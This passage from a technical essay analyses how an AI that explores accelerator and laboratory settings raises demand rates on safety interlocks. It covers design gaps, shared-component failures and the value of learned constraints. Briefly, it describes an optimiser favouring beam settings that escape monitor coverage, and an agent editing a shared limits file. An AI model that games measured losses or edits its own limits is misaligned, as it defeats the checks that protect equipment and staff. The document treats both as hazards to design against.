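An exploring AI may produce far more demands. In the 74-turn training run at PSI, Haj Tahar and colleagues recorded 51 interlocks in 7.8 hours, or 6.5 an hour. Some of these may not have been demands on the hardware protection. If all of them were, and the AI explored all year at that rate, the bracket would be almost exactly 1 and an accident would happen about every 500 years. Accidents would be only 2.7 times as frequent, even with about 57,000 times as many demands.

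This is because a demand can do harm only if the hardware has already failed, and in this model extra demands don't make it fail more often. They only make it more likely that a demand arrives between a failure and the next test. Multiplying the probability of failure on demand by 6.5 demands an hour would wrongly predict an accident every six days.

Manual tuning can also produce high demand rates. PSI's operators triggered about ten interlocks an hour when they changed the configuration by hand. But they finished in little more than an hour, whereas a program can explore for weeks.

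At 6.5 demands an hour, more frequent testing would hardly help. Engineers would have to test the protection every 15 minutes to halve the accident rate. More reliable parts or a second channel would help more. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a protection system with two channels and found that, over part of the range of demand rates, more frequent demands made accidents rarer. A demand can reveal that one channel has failed while the other still works. This helps only if someone checks how each channel responded, as CERN does after every beam dump.

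### Gaps in the design

The formula covers random hardware faults, in which a part that used to work breaks. A protection system can also fail when every part works, because someone set a threshold too high or nobody thought of a dangerous combination of settings. Routine tests rarely find these mistakes, because they check whether the system does what its designers intended.

A gap is there from the start, so its accident rate grows in proportion to the number of demands:

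accident rate from gaps = D × share of demands that meet a gap

Suppose 1 demand in 10,000 meets a gap. Nobody has measured this share for an exploring AI, so the figure, like the hardware failure rate, is only illustrative.

| Demand rate | Average time between accidents from random faults | Average time between accidents from design gaps |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 10,350 years | 100,000 years |
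| One a year | 1,360 years | 10,000 years |
| 100 a year | 506 years | 100 years |
| 6.5 an hour | 501 years | 64 days |

With these numbers, gaps and random faults cause equally many accidents at about 20 demands a year. Above that rate, gaps cause more, and at 6.5 demands an hour they cause nearly 3,000 times as many. A protection system that has worked for decades under human operators may have gaps that have gone unnoticed because there were too few demands to expose them.

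The 64-day figure is based on a machine that recovers from each trip within minutes. The LHC needs at least 2.4 hours, so if operators wanted to lose no more than a tenth of their time, an AI there could cause only about one trip a day. Even at that rate, gaps would cause an accident every 27 years.

Treating the share as constant is also a simplification. An AI that keeps returning to the same few settings may never encounter a new gap, and engineers would close a gap after the first accident. But an optimiser searches for settings with low measured losses. If the beam strikes a place that no monitor covers, the measured loss is low, so the optimiser may favour settings that send the beam there.

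Incident records suggest that design gaps are common. *Out of control* (2003), published by the British safety regulator HSE, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and later changes in 20%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and dates from 1995 or earlier, but HSE still considered the findings valid in 2003.

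A threshold set too high can leave a gap in protection. Holzer, Dehning and colleagues report in *Beam Loss Monitoring System for the LHC* that CERN planned to set the thresholds in the LHC's arcs at 30% of the predicted quench level, and at first required those predictions to be accurate only to within a factor of five. If a prediction were five times too high, the threshold would be 1.5 times the true quench level. The monitor could then meet its target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and still let the magnet quench. The later requirement, accuracy within a factor of two, would put the threshold at no more than 60% of the true level.

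### When layers share a part

Engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of several layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if a command gate misses 1 in 100 dangerous commands and a hardware interlock misses 1 in 1,000, both should miss the same command 1 in 100,000 times.

Now suppose both layers use the same loss monitor, and 1 time in 1,000 it reads too low. The probability that both layers miss the danger becomes:

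0.001 + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

The shared monitor makes the combination about 100 times worse, and the gate adds almost no protection beyond the interlock. This is a common-cause failure. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand advise including a separate item in the calculation for anything whose loss would disable the whole function, such as a power supply.

Multiplying failure probabilities can greatly underestimate risk when safeguards share parts. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives a road tunnel case study, with adjusted but realistic figures, of a fire in which automatic smoke extraction, manual smoke extraction and evacuation all fail. With the starting values, multiplying the three failure probabilities predicts this outcome about once in 320 years. But all three safeguards need the same plant control system, and some also share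 fans or an operator. Including these shared parts shortens the interval to about 42 years.

A shared network can have the same effect. If the AI's commands, the gate's measurements and the operator's stop button all use one network, an overload could leave a bad setting in place and prevent both the gate and the operator from correcting it.

A shared, editable file of limits is worse, because one wrong entry can make every layer fail even when the equipment works. Suppose the optimiser, the gate and the interlock all read a magnet's maximum current from one file, and someone types 50 amperes instead of 5. All three will accept 40 amperes. An agent with permission to edit the file could make the same change. The interlock needs its own copy of the limit that the AI cannot edit and that a second person has checked against the magnet's specification.

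Separate sensors restore some of the benefit of multiplication. Guaglio and colleagues calculated that the expected number of destroyed magnets would fall about twentyfold if 95 of the 100 dangerous losses a year reached at least two distant monitors, instead of all 100 reaching only one. Dehning's *Beam Loss Monitor System for Machine Protection* explains that quench detectors provide a second, independent way to detect losses longer than 10 milliseconds, but only the loss monitors can detect shorter ones.

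### Three hazards

The six questions lead to different protection against a fast beam loss, the gradual activation of components (lost particles making them radioactive) and damage that ruins a laboratory sample.

| Question | Fast beam loss | Activation | Ruined sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Milliseconds or less | Hours to months | Seconds to minutes |
| Reversible? | No | Partly, because radioactivity decays | No, but usually replaceable |
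| Independent sensor? | Loss and magnet-current monitors | Loss monitors and radiation surveys | Often none |
| Fixed limit? | Yes, a loss threshold | Yes, a daily total of lost beam | Only on retries and materials |
| How often does the AI approach it? | Up to several times an hour | All the time, in small amounts | Often |
| Main protection | Hardware interlocks and absorbers | Learned constraint, with a fixed daily total | Learned constraint, with a cap on retries |

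**Fast beam loss.** Suppose a laboratory will accept one accident from design gaps in 100 years. At 6.5 demands an hour, this means at most 1 demand in 5.7 million can expose a gap. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 17 million demands without a failure, which would take 300 years. Since they can't test for that long, they have to reduce the number of demands or the harm each one can do.

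A weak beam does less harm, and engineers can narrow the AI's range to avoid any gaps they find before raising the intensity. But some gaps appear only at high intensity, so the hardware interlocks and absorbers are still essential.

**Activation.** Lost beam makes components radioactive, which exposes the people who later repair them. This was one reason PSI trained its policies at only 20 microamperes. The hazard accumulates and no single moment is dangerous, so a threshold on each reading is a poor limit. Suppose a machine may lose an average of 10 nanoamperes (nA) over a day, or 240 nA-hours in total. A tuning step that loses 300 nA for ten seconds uses only 0.83 nA-hours, but 288 such steps in a row would use the whole day's allowance in 48 minutes.

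A learned constraint suits this hazard because it can balance small losses against a better beam. A separate counter should add up the losses and stop the exploration at 240 nA-hours. This counter can be much simpler and slower than a beam interlock. If the counter fails, a routine radiation survey can reveal the problem before the activation becomes severe, provided the survey uses its own instruments.

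If an AI prepares 400 samples a week at $10 each and ruins 5% of them, the laboratory loses $200 a week. A dedicated safety system would probably cost more than it saved. The AI can learn from these failures, and a fixed cap on retries and materials limits the loss in any one night. This conclusion changes if the sample is irreplaceable. It also changes if the same mistake could release something toxic or start a runaway reaction, and that hazard needs its own calculation.

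### What a learned constraint is worth

A learned constraint can help a lot where design gaps are the main danger. If it prevents 90% of demands of every kind, the demand rate in the example falls from 6.5 to 0.65 an hour, and accidents from gaps happen every 641 days instead of every 64. It also prevents most trips.

However, the learned constraint may mainly prevent demands that the interlocks would have handled anyway. If it learned from the same loss monitors that trigger the interlocks, it will be best at avoiding the losses those monitors can detect. Suppose it prevents 90% of ordinary demands but none of those the interlocks miss. Operators would see about 90% fewer trips, but accidents would still happen every 64 days. A drop in trips is therefore good evidence that the experiment is running better, but only weak evidence that it is safer.

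Learned constraints also allow finer limits. Fixed ranges have to be narrow enough that even the worst combination of settings is safe, which excludes many harmless combinations. Halving the range of each of the 14 controls at PSI would leave one in 16,384 of the original combinations. A model that predicts how the controls act together could allow many more. Problems such as bubbles in a sample have no simple threshold, so a learned constraint may be the only practical limit.

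The argument for hard limits is that engineers can verify them. They can test whether a circuit trips at 30 nA, estimate how often its parts fail, and expect it to respond the same way after the AI has retrained. Software is harder to rate. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) warns that engineers may be unable to prove a claimed integrity level if they cannot derive the software's failure rate with confidence. An unsupported estimate does not solve this problem, as the Therac-25's 10⁻¹¹ failure probability showed. For a learned constraint, even a failure rate measured in ordinary operation may not apply when the AI explores unfamiliar settings.

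For hazards that do irreversible damage, the cautious approach is to leave the learned constraint out of the risk calculation. The hard limits and absorbers should keep the risk acceptable without it, even at the highest demand rate that exploration could plausibly produce. If they can't, the laboratory should restrict the exploration further. For inexpensive or reversible damage, the constraint's measured performance is enough to justify including it in the calculation, because a wrong estimate would do little harm.

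Laboratories can measure the demand rate by logging each time the AI reaches a limit, and they should repeat the measurement whenever the AI or the machine changes. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* calculates that if a plant's real demand rate is higher than its designers assumed, accidents can happen at nearly ten times the tolerable rate, even when the protection meets its specification. A laboratory that replaces occasional manual tuning with continuous exploration could easily underestimate the demand rate if it kept using its old estimate.
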